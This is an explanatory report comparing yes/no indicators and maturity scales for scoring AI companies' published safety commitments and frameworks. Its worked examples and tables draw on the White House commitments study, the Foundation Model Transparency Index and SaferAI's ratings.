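# Yes/no indicators and maturity scales for scoring AI companies' safety commitments

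## What is being scored, and what are the two ways of scoring it?

AI companies have made many public promises, called commitments in this report, about how they will handle the dangers of their models. Most are voluntary, and outsiders usually have little beyond a company's own account to judge whether it has kept them. Academic researchers and non-profit groups have therefore begun to score these commitments by checking what a company has published against a list of tests and giving it a percentage or a grade.

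Much of the scoring concerns the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea secured from sixteen companies. The companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which brought the total to twenty.

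### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the central commitment, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework is how a company shows that it has met the rest of the text, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents.

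The first outcome, which takes up five of the eight paragraphs, is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They assess a model before deploying it and set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They explain how they chose those thresholds and how they will stay within them. They also set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and pledge, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all. The second outcome is accountability inside the company, through governance arrangements, assigned roles and enough resources. The third is transparency towards outsiders, including about how, "if at all", governments, academics or civil society take part in judging the risks.

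The deadline is definite, and the signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But the text has no equivalent test for the commitments themselves. It has no rule for how much of the eight paragraphs a framework must cover to count, and no body has the job of checking. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, for instance where companies undertake to assess risks during training and to consult their home governments about thresholds. Companies may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. An outsider who finds nothing on a given point can't easily tell whether the company has done nothing or is using this exception.

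Some people who welcomed the commitments still expected outsiders to judge them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government release that they would help the public decide whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought regulation would have to accompany voluntary commitments like these.

The White House commitments have the same gap as Seoul's. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies from 2023 onwards. They found no monitoring mechanism and no "decidable criteria", meaning wording that would let a reader settle whether a company had done enough. Anyone scoring such commitments therefore has to decide what counts as enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues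 advised governments to state, next to each commitment, its goal and the evidence that would suffice to show it had been met.

Companies' safety commitments keep changing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger points. Companies also keep making new commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed a four-point plan at the White House at the end of September 2026.

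### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a system that escapes human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

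*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components of a safety framework. The company sets out how its systems could lead to a catastrophe, how it will test for the relevant capabilities, what safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and who inside the company makes sure that all this happens. The risk threshold is central to the framework. It is the level of danger or capability at which the company is required to act. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

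Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each company sets its own. Two frameworks can therefore have the same four components but commit their companies to very different things, which is a large part of why scorers want to examine what each framework contains.

### A list of yes/no questions, or a ladder

An indicator, which some schemes call a criterion, is the smallest item a scorer judges. The two scoring methods differ in the answers they allow.

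A binary indicator is 1 if the company meets a stated test and 0 if it doesn't. A broad promise is split into several of these indicators, and the score is the share that the company meets. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 binary indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives scores out of 100, takes the same approach.

Most practices come in degrees, however, so a yes/no scorer has to decide how much of a practice is enough for a yes. That point is the pass mark. The scorer sets it for the company, whereas a risk threshold is set by the company for its models. One of the White House indicators is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. Wang and colleagues gave the point only if the company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, or authority to deal with risks.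 Other scorers could have set the pass mark higher or lower, since the White House text doesn't specify one.

A maturity scale is an ordered set of levels, from absent to exemplary, on which the scorer places a practice or the company's description of it. Each level has a level description, which specifies what a document must contain to earn that level. Alaga and colleagues' rubric has six levels, from A to F. A framework earns an A on a criterion if any further improvement would be marginal, a C if it satisfies the core of the criterion but leaves notable room for improvement, and an F if almost every part needs work. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, uses seven levels with percentages attached in its ratings.

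### Why the size of the steps matters

An ordered scale only ranks its levels. B is better than C, and C is better than D, but moving from D to C may be much harder than moving from C to B. Averages have a plain interpretation only on a scale with equal steps, such as length in centimetres, where the distances between values are also meaningful.

When grades are averaged, the ranking of frameworks can depend on which numbers stand for the letters. In an invented example with two criteria, one framework earns an A for transparency and an F for feasibility, and another earns a C for both. If A to F stand for 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first framework averages 2.5 and the second 3, so the second ranks higher. If they stand for 10, 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 instead, the levels keep the same order, but the first framework averages 5 and the second 4, so the first ranks higher. The level descriptions give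 no reason to prefer either set of numbers. Alaga and colleagues prefer to report a grade for each criterion and think that a single overall grade would lose important nuance.

Yes/no scoring avoids the question of how large the steps within an item should be, but the total still depends on how much each item counts. Giving each yes one point is a decision to treat all the indicators as equally important. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 White House indicators, so it scored 83.3%. Under this scoring, joining an information-sharing forum, which all sixteen companies had done, counts as much as running a programme to detect insider threats, for which only Anthropic showed evidence.

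### One sentence, scored twice

Suppose a safety framework contains this sentence, which is invented but of a common type: "We may engage outside experts to test our models where appropriate."

Two scorers can disagree on a yes/no indicator such as "Does the company provide for outside experts to test its models?" One gives a 1 because the company's framework mentions outside experts as testers of its models. The other gives a 0 because the sentence mentioning them would still be true if the company never called any in. Neither has misread the sentence. Replacing "provide for" with "commit to" in the indicator would support the 0, and replacing it with "mention" would support the 1, so the score depends a good deal on a verb that the scorers themselves chose.

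A scorer with a maturity scale might have the following ladder, also invented.

| Level | Level description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Outside testing does not appear |
| 1 | A bare mention of outside testing |
| 2 | Some account of who tests or when, with most details missing |
| 3 | A firm undertaking that covers who tests, when, and which models |
| 4 | As level 3, plus the testers' access and the company's response to a bad result |
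| 5 | As level 4, plus an independent check that the testing is sound |

The sentence could score a 1 or a 2, but no higher. One reader might give it a 2 because it says who tests ("outside experts") and, loosely, when ("where appropriate"). A strict reader would give it a 1, because "where appropriate" sets no real condition and "experts" could be almost anybody. The two readers still disagree, but the maturity scale puts them one level apart instead of at opposite ends.

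The most visible problem is discretionary language, such as "may" and "where appropriate", which leaves the company free not to act. A scorer has to decide how much credit to give a sentence that names a sensible practice without committing the company to it.

Now suppose the company does bring in outside experts, but only for one of its three new models and only to test for cyberattack skills. A yes/no scorer must either pass or fail this partial compliance. A maturity scale has levels in between, but the scorer still has to decide whether one model in three counts as low or moderate.

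Poor quality is harder to see from outside. If the company rewrote its sentence as "We will engage outside experts to test every model before release" and did so every time, it would be clear about whether it will act, and its practice would be complete. But the experts might be the wrong ones, or might have had two days and no access to the model without its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (the SaferAI study), Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) concede that, under their own scoring, a company could earn credit for promising third-party audits and then pick auditors with too little expertise or independence.

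### Existence, content and conduct

A score can measure whether an AI company has a safety framework, what the framework says, or how carefully the company acts. Scorers should keep these three things separate. When the Seoul commitments came out, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people noted which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether anyone followed them.

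Whether a company has published a safety framework is usually easy to score, but even this indicator needs a threshold for what counts. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview from METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two of the twenty signatories are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists both in a separate note, and METR adds that listing a document does not endorse its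 substance.

The twelve companies' documents differ in content, which a table of who has published and who hasn't would not show. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave overall scores between 8% and 34%.

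Most people presumably care about conduct, which is the hardest thing to assess. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues mention this case as a limit of their method, since they take each framework at face value. They may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them, and underrate one that is careful in private but writes little down. They think outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits.

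Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct, because they ask what companies have done about their promises. But they rely entirely on what the companies chose to publish, using no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. They give a 1 when they find enough public documentation from the company, so a 0 may mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Secrecy can be sensible on a subject like the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Alaga and colleagues include audits among the ways to apply their rubric, and an audit with access to confidential information and key staff could assess conduct directly. So far, the yes/no indices and maturity scales that outsiders have applied to AI companies mostly score whether documents exist and what they contain.

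## How does a yes/no index turn a promise into a score?

The White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index score companies in nearly the same way, since Wang and colleagues modelled the study's scoring on the index's first edition. The scorers split a promise or a topic into parts, write a test for each part and collect what the company has published. Two people then score every part independently and discuss their differences. The index's team also lets companies contest their scores before it finalises the totals.

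### What the two schemes cover

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4, that companies adapt for many products. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers of such models on how much they disclose. Transparency is too broad to score directly, so they broke it into 100 yes/no indicators. They call the result a composite index. The United Nations' Human Development Index is another example, which combines several measurements into one number for each country.

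*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, has 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Some cover the same matters as the safety commitments, such as whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, which outsiders tested the model before release, and how the company protects whistleblowers. But a company can also earn points by disclosing how much water it used in training or how it organises its staff.

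Thirteen companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all focus on business customers, averaged 78 and raised the overall mean. The seven companies below them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36. The overall mean was 58 a year earlier, but the team left only nine indicators unchanged, so some of the fall may be due to the changes in the indicators.

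This edition came out on 9 December 2025, the date of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October 2026, describes the index as in its third edition.

For their one-off White House study, Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies passed 256 of the 480 tests, an average of 53.3%. Scores ran from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish, while the other fifteen had more than a year. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

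A low score means different things in the two schemes because their indicators come from different sources. The White House indicators come from a text that the companies had agreed to. The transparency indicators come from research literature and public debate about what developers ought to disclose, so a company that fails one of them has usually not broken any promise. IBM's score of 95 reflects a high level of openness but doesn't measure how well the company kept its commitments.

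### Splitting up a commitment

The seventh White House commitment has five clauses. Companies commit to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse and harm on a company's products), advance AI safety research, advance privacy, protect children, and work "to proactively manage the risks of AI". Wang and colleagues wrote one indicator for each of the first four clauses and none for the fifth, so how well a company manages the risks of its models has no effect on its score for this commitment.

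The commitment's title also mentions research on harmful bias and discrimination. None of the four indicators covers bias, and Adobe seems to have lost a point because of this. The table shows how many companies passed each indicator, with Adobe's results as an example.

| Indicator | Companies that passed, out of 16 | Adobe's score | What the scorers found at Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowers trust and safety teams | 2 | 0 | An AI ethics engineering team, but no clear evidence that Adobe empowers its trust and safety staff |
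| Advances AI safety research | 12 | 0 | Research on fairness, which they did not count as safety research |
| Advances privacy | 10 | 0 | Nothing relevant |
| Protects children | 11 | 1 | A zero-tolerance policy on child sexual abuse material, with tools that detect and block known content |

Adobe passed one of the four indicators, so it scored 25% on the commitment. Google was the only company to pass all four. If the scorers had added a fifth indicator based on the mention of bias in the commitment's title, Adobe would probably have passed it for its fairness research and scored 40%.

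### Writing the tests

Each White House indicator is a word-for-word excerpt from the commitments. This ties the scoring to what the companies signed, but scorers can't tell from a phrase like "protecting children" when to give the point. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a more specific test for each indicator.

Only Google and Inflection passed the test for trust and safety teams, which requires an identified team with adequate resources or authority. Both had included trust and safety assessments in their pre-launch process for models and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious actors. Anthropic calls speeding up safety work a key goal of the whole company, but it failed because the scorers found no evidence that it empowered a trust and safety team in particular. Amazon failed too, since describing how it trained employees on fairness and privacy wasn't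 enough to pass. OpenAI also failed this test but came first overall, while Inflection scored only 36.7% overall.

Some of the tests add conditions that aren't in the White House text. The companies promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments, but the scorers counted only information that a company hadn't already made public. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers credited this under public reporting but not under information sharing. Their reading is sensible, since a separate commitment already covers public reporting, but Meta's isn't absurd.

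Wang and colleagues developed their criteria while scoring, when two scorers disagreed about an indicator. This is a practical way to find unclear criteria, but it means that the companies could not have known the criteria when they wrote their documents, and that the scorers had already seen some of the evidence when they decided what would count.

The transparency index gives companies more advance notice of how they will be scored. Each indicator in the 2025 edition has a name, a short definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. For instance, the indicator "Model cost" is defined as "What is the cost of building the model?", and the notes and example show how much detail a company must disclose to get the point. In 2025, seven companies wrote their own reports on the 100 indicators. The team gave them four weeks, or up to six on request.

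The team also wrote tests for cases in which a company lacks the information. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much energy the training used. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, it can still get the point if it discloses that it doesn't have the figure and names the supplier that does.

### Gathering the evidence

Both teams normally score a company on its flagship model and accept only what the company has disclosed. Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They then used a language model to run a search for each company and indicator, reviewed every document it returned, and pooled the results. For the first transparency index, Bommasani and colleagues did a structured search for each indicator, with a cut-off date of 15 September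 2023.

A search like this can miss relevant information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measured how much when compiling reports for the six companies that hadn't submitted their own. Its researchers searched by hand and separately had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on 8. The extra information would not always have changed a score, and experts had to check the agent's results because some only looked relevant. Still, the researchers were specialists who had spent weeks on the work, and they overlooked something on at least eight indicators for every company.

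Wang and colleagues give a 0 either when the documents they found don't contain enough evidence or when they found no relevant documents. The total doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the published reasons do. Adobe got 19 zeros. For ten of them, including all three on the security of model weights, the scorers found nothing relevant. For the other nine, they found something and explained why it fell short. For example, Adobe described internal red-teaming of its image generator, in which staff attacked the system to find weaknesses, but got a 0 because it was unclear which risks they had tested for.

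Adobe could change that zero by publishing a paragraph about its testing, if the testing was as broad as the commitment requires. The ten other zeros are harder to interpret, because the search may also have missed something Adobe published.

In 2025, companies that prepared their own transparency reports, rather than relying on others to find the information, scored considerably higher than the rest. The index's team takes this as a sign that scores depend a good deal on the effort companies put into disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all submitted reports, but so did Meta and OpenAI, which scored in the middle group.

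### Two scorers and a right of reply

After the evidence is collected, two people score each indicator independently. In the first transparency index, they recorded a score, a source and a written justification each time, producing 1,000 records for ten companies. In the White House study, the scorers also had to supply a quotation. This requirement makes it harder to award a point based on a general impression of the company, and it lets an outsider check the decision.

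Bommasani and colleagues found that when two scorers disagreed, one had often missed a relevant document, or the two had interpreted the details of the indicator differently. They discussed each case and settled on a score. The White House scorers had more trouble agreeing. They initially differed on roughly a quarter of the scores, and the vague wording of the commitments was one of the main reasons. All the authors then discussed the disputed scores until they agreed.

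The two schemes differ in the right of reply they give companies. In 2023, the index's team sent every company its 100 scores with the reasons for them and gave it two working weeks to object. A company could challenge a score by pointing to information that was public before the cut-off date. All ten companies replied and eight contested particular scores, but the team left most of those scores unchanged. According to Bommasani and colleagues, many objections came from misunderstandings of an indicator or of the reasons for a score, and the team tightened its definitions in response. The 2025 team gave companies a week for a first reply, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during the exchange that followed.

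Wang and colleagues describe a shorter process that goes straight from their own discussion to the final score. This protects the result from lobbying, but nobody with inside knowledge could point out a document the search had missed. That matters in a study where so many zeros were given because the search found nothing.

### Adding up the passes

The last step is simple arithmetic:

**Score = 100 × (number of indicators passed ÷ total number of indicators)**

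Google passed 23 of the 30 White House indicators, so it scored 100 × 23 ÷ 30, or 76.7%. The transparency index has 100 indicators, so a company's score is the number it passes.

Both schemes use a weighted score with every weight set to 1. In general, if each indicator *i* has a result *x*ᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and a weight *w*ᵢ for its importance, the score is 100 × Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all indicators.

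Weighting every indicator equally gives some commitments more weight than others, because some have more parts. The commitment on public reporting was split into seven indicators and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws into two. Public reporting therefore counts three and a half times as much in the total because of the number of items in the White House's sentence, which has little to do with how much each commitment matters for safety.

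Counting by indicator or by commitment can change the ranking. Google leads Microsoft by 76.7% to 73.3% when each indicator counts equally. Wang and colleagues also give each company's percentage for each of the eight commitments. Averaging those percentages, so that each commitment counts equally, puts Microsoft ahead by 74% to 72% and lowers the average for all sixteen companies from 53% to 49%. Neither method is wrong, and the White House text gives no guidance on which to prefer.

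Adding up the points also lets a pass on one indicator offset a failure on another. Meta scored 66.7% overall despite earning no points for protecting its model weights. A plain sum sets no minimum for any single commitment, but someone who thinks the theft of a dangerous model would be catastrophic might want one for protecting weights, whatever the total.

Some indicators don't apply to every company. Four of the White House indicators concern watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated sound and images, but only eight of the sixteen companies made models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave the other eight, including Anthropic, these points by default. Four of the 24 passes behind Anthropic's 80% came this way, and leaving those indicators out would give it 20 out of 26, or 77%. The default helps weak companies more than strong ones, since four points make up a larger part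 of a low score. It also explains why watermarking, with an average of 92%, looks like the commitment that companies kept best. The average was 84% among the eight companies it applied to.

This rule may also explain why the study reports two different scores for Palantir. In the table of individual results, the company has all three points for protecting model weights and 47% overall. In the text, it has none of the three and 36.7% overall. The same three points account for the study's two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Most likely, somebody counted the indicators as not applicable to Palantir at one stage and as failed at another. Only the 47% score fits the overall mean of 53.3%. The slip is small, and readers can trace it because the study includes every score.

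### Why score only yes or no?

Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for scoring each indicator only 0 or 1. Scorers can concentrate on one sharp distinction. A narrow test leaves less room for subjective judgement in the initial scoring. And simpler indicators overlap less, so each measures a separate aspect of transparency. Wang and colleagues repeat the first two reasons and add that they wanted to break the commitments into pieces small enough to judge yes or no.

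The first reason is convincing, because it is easier to settle whether a document names a trust and safety team than to rate the team's standing out of ten. The second is true only during scoring, because the scorers had already judged what counts as authority or adequate resources when they wrote the test. But they made that judgement once, in public, and applied the same test to all sixteen companies.

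Yes/no indicators can still overlap, depending on how the scorers split the text. The scorers counted Amazon's membership of the Frontier Model Forum twice, giving the company one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The two watermarking indicators, for sound and for images, quote the same sentence of the commitments.

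Each failed indicator identifies something specific that a company could change. In 2023 the highest total on the transparency index was 54 out of 100, but 82 of the indicators were each passed by at least one company. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies could improve a lot by copying what their competitors already disclosed. A single overall grade for each company would not have shown this.

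Both teams concede that yes/no scoring can discard valuable information. Wang and colleagues call it "potentially reductive" but argue that many small indicators together give a graded result. On the seventh commitment, for example, a company can score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wang and colleagues also published their evidence, so anyone who dislikes their scheme can use it to build another.

The first reply works for a commitment as a whole but not within an indicator, where a company that narrowly misses the test gets the same 0 as one that has published nothing. The second reply is more useful, as Adobe's results show. If a scorer gave half a point for each of the nine zeros where Adobe had published something that fell short, Adobe's total would rise from 11 to 15.5 out of 30, and its score from 36.7% to 51.7%. That would probably be too generous, since some of what the scorers found had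 little to do with the indicator. Someone would have to read the reasons for the nine zeros and decide how much each is worth.

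## How does a maturity scale assign a level?

If everything that falls short gets half a point, as in the Adobe example, a near miss and a passing mention get the same score. A maturity scale separates them because it has several levels between zero and full marks.

Maturity scales come from software engineering. Around 1990, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a way to judge the companies that wrote its software. The model has five levels, from "initial", where a project's success depends largely on individual effort, to "optimizing", where the organisation measures its own work and keeps improving it.

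An organisation reaches a level only when it has all the required practices for that level and the levels below. Level 2 includes planning projects, tracking progress, checking quality and controlling changes to the software. A company with superb planning and quality checks but no control over changes would stay at level 1.

On maturity scales for AI companies, scorers judge each criterion separately and usually average the results, so every improvement earns some credit, even if other practices are missing. But an average can hide a serious gap, just as a sum of yes/no points can.

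### SaferAI's seven levels

SaferAI has changed its rating scale. In the first edition, from October 2024, it scored companies from 0 to 5 and treated anything above 4 as strong. By July 2025 it was scoring 65 criteria from 0% to 100%, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The later study by Stelling and colleagues also has 65 criteria, and scores each at one of seven levels.

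| Level | What the safety framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A minimal reference, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign that the company has started to think about implementation, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach and partial implementation, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and apparently thorough implementation, with minor gaps |
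| 90% | Comprehensive detail and apparently complete implementation, with attention to unusual cases |
| 100% | An exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The steps between levels are 10, 15, 25, 25, 15 and 10 percentage points. They are smallest at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think that telling a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than telling two middling efforts apart. Many scores fall near the bottom of the scale, where the steps are small. For example, no company scored above 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

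Several level descriptions refer to implementation, but the scorers read only the safety frameworks, so they are judging how fully a company describes its practice. In the first edition, SaferAI also counted model cards and research papers. It dropped them partly because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic wrote about open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but an outsider can't tell from that whether the company still does it. Large companies also publish more, so counting everything would favour them. Model cards vary in detail even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

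The price of this choice is that a company gets no credit for a good practice that it documents somewhere else.

### From a passage to a percentage

All 65 criteria use the same seven descriptions. Each criterion contains a checklist of what the framework should cover on its subject.

One criterion is that the company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words. According to the checklist, the framework should state this maximum clearly and explicitly for each type of risk. A company could express it as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it would not accept. A scorer looks for passages on these points and decides which of the seven levels fits them. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any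 condition that a reader could check.

The checklist reduces the need for the scorer's judgement but doesn't remove it. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. They also score discretionary language lower than a firm commitment, so the level depends on the verbs a company uses as well as the amount of detail it gives.

SaferAI's scale can be stricter than a yes/no indicator, as Cohere's score shows. One criterion covers whether a company justifies leaving some risks out. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models that copy themselves, arguing that research on how likely these are is still immature. Cohere would pass a yes/no indicator such as "Does the company give a reason for the risks it excludes?" On SaferAI's scale it got at most 10%, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above that. A reader could reasonably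 argue for 25%, because Cohere does give a reason.

SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, it published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement, over 100,000 words in all, so readers have plenty of material for disputing a score. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four parts of the assessment, and another did the fourth. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasoning was sound and the companies were treated consistently. In the White House study and the transparency index, by contrast, two people independently scored every item.

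### Combining the criteria

The 65 criteria belong to four dimensions:

- Risk identification covers how a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers its risk tolerance and the measurable thresholds that follow from it.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards, including security against theft of the model, and monitoring of whether they work.
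- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within a dimension, SaferAI weights each criterion by how important it thinks the practice is. These weights are SaferAI's opinion, but it chose them deliberately, whereas the White House study unintentionally gave more weight to commitments that had more parts.

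For some criteria, a company can reach the same goal in two ways, and SaferAI takes the higher of the two scores. For example, a company may test its models rigorously itself or have third parties do it. If its framework earned 25% for its own testing and 75% for outside testing, it would get 75%, not the average of 50%. Otherwise, a company that relied on good outside testers would lose points for not duplicating their work.

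The score for a dimension is a weighted average. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the company's level on it is *s*ᵢ, then:

**Dimension score = Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ**

This is the formula for a weighted yes/no score, except that *s*ᵢ can take seven values instead of two. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimension scores. For example, Anthropic's dimension scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% give an overall score of 34%.

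Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the same weights. The invented example below has two companies and three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its risks | 50 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Sets thresholds | 30 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
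| Appoints a risk officer | 20 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| **Weighted average** | | **27.5%** | **25%** | **42.5%** |

Neither company scores above 27.5%, but a company that copied the better of their provisions each time would reach 42.5%. This makes it harder for a company to say that a higher score is unrealistic, since some competitor has already written each of the provisions. The 42.5% ceiling depends on which companies are in the sample, and adding a company can raise it but never lower it.

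### What the companies scored

The median company scored 18% overall, and the peer ceiling was 54%.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
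| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **54%** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** |

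G42's third place needs a caveat, which Stelling and colleagues disclose themselves: SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

SaferAI deliberately set a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet, with criteria drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe. A more realistic comparison is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get by adopting the best provision its competitors had written on each criterion. Anthropic could have gained about 20 points this way, and the median company could have tripled its score. Whether this would make anyone safer depends on whether better frameworks go with lower risk, which Stelling and colleagues openly assume.

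The ceiling also varies widely between dimensions. In governance it is 75%, while the median score is 20%, so good provisions exist but few companies have adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39%, so a company that copied the best existing provisions would still score low. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be invented.

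The ranking depends on the rule for combining dimension scores. Using each company's lowest dimension score as its overall score would come closer to the Capability Maturity Model's requirement that everything be in place. OpenAI would then lead with 28%, ahead of Anthropic with 21%. xAI would drop from eighth place to joint last with Cohere, because it scored only 5% on risk treatment. A reader who thinks good governance can't make up for missing safeguards should probably look at the four dimension scores and ignore the average.

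These scores are no longer the latest. SaferAI assessed Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI kept to the older policy because it was more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, and SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

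### A rubric from A to F

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues covers the same kind of document with far fewer and broader criteria. Its seven criteria correspond roughly to the three outcomes of the Seoul commitments.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would it probably keep risks acceptable? |
| | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? |
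| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? |
| | Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

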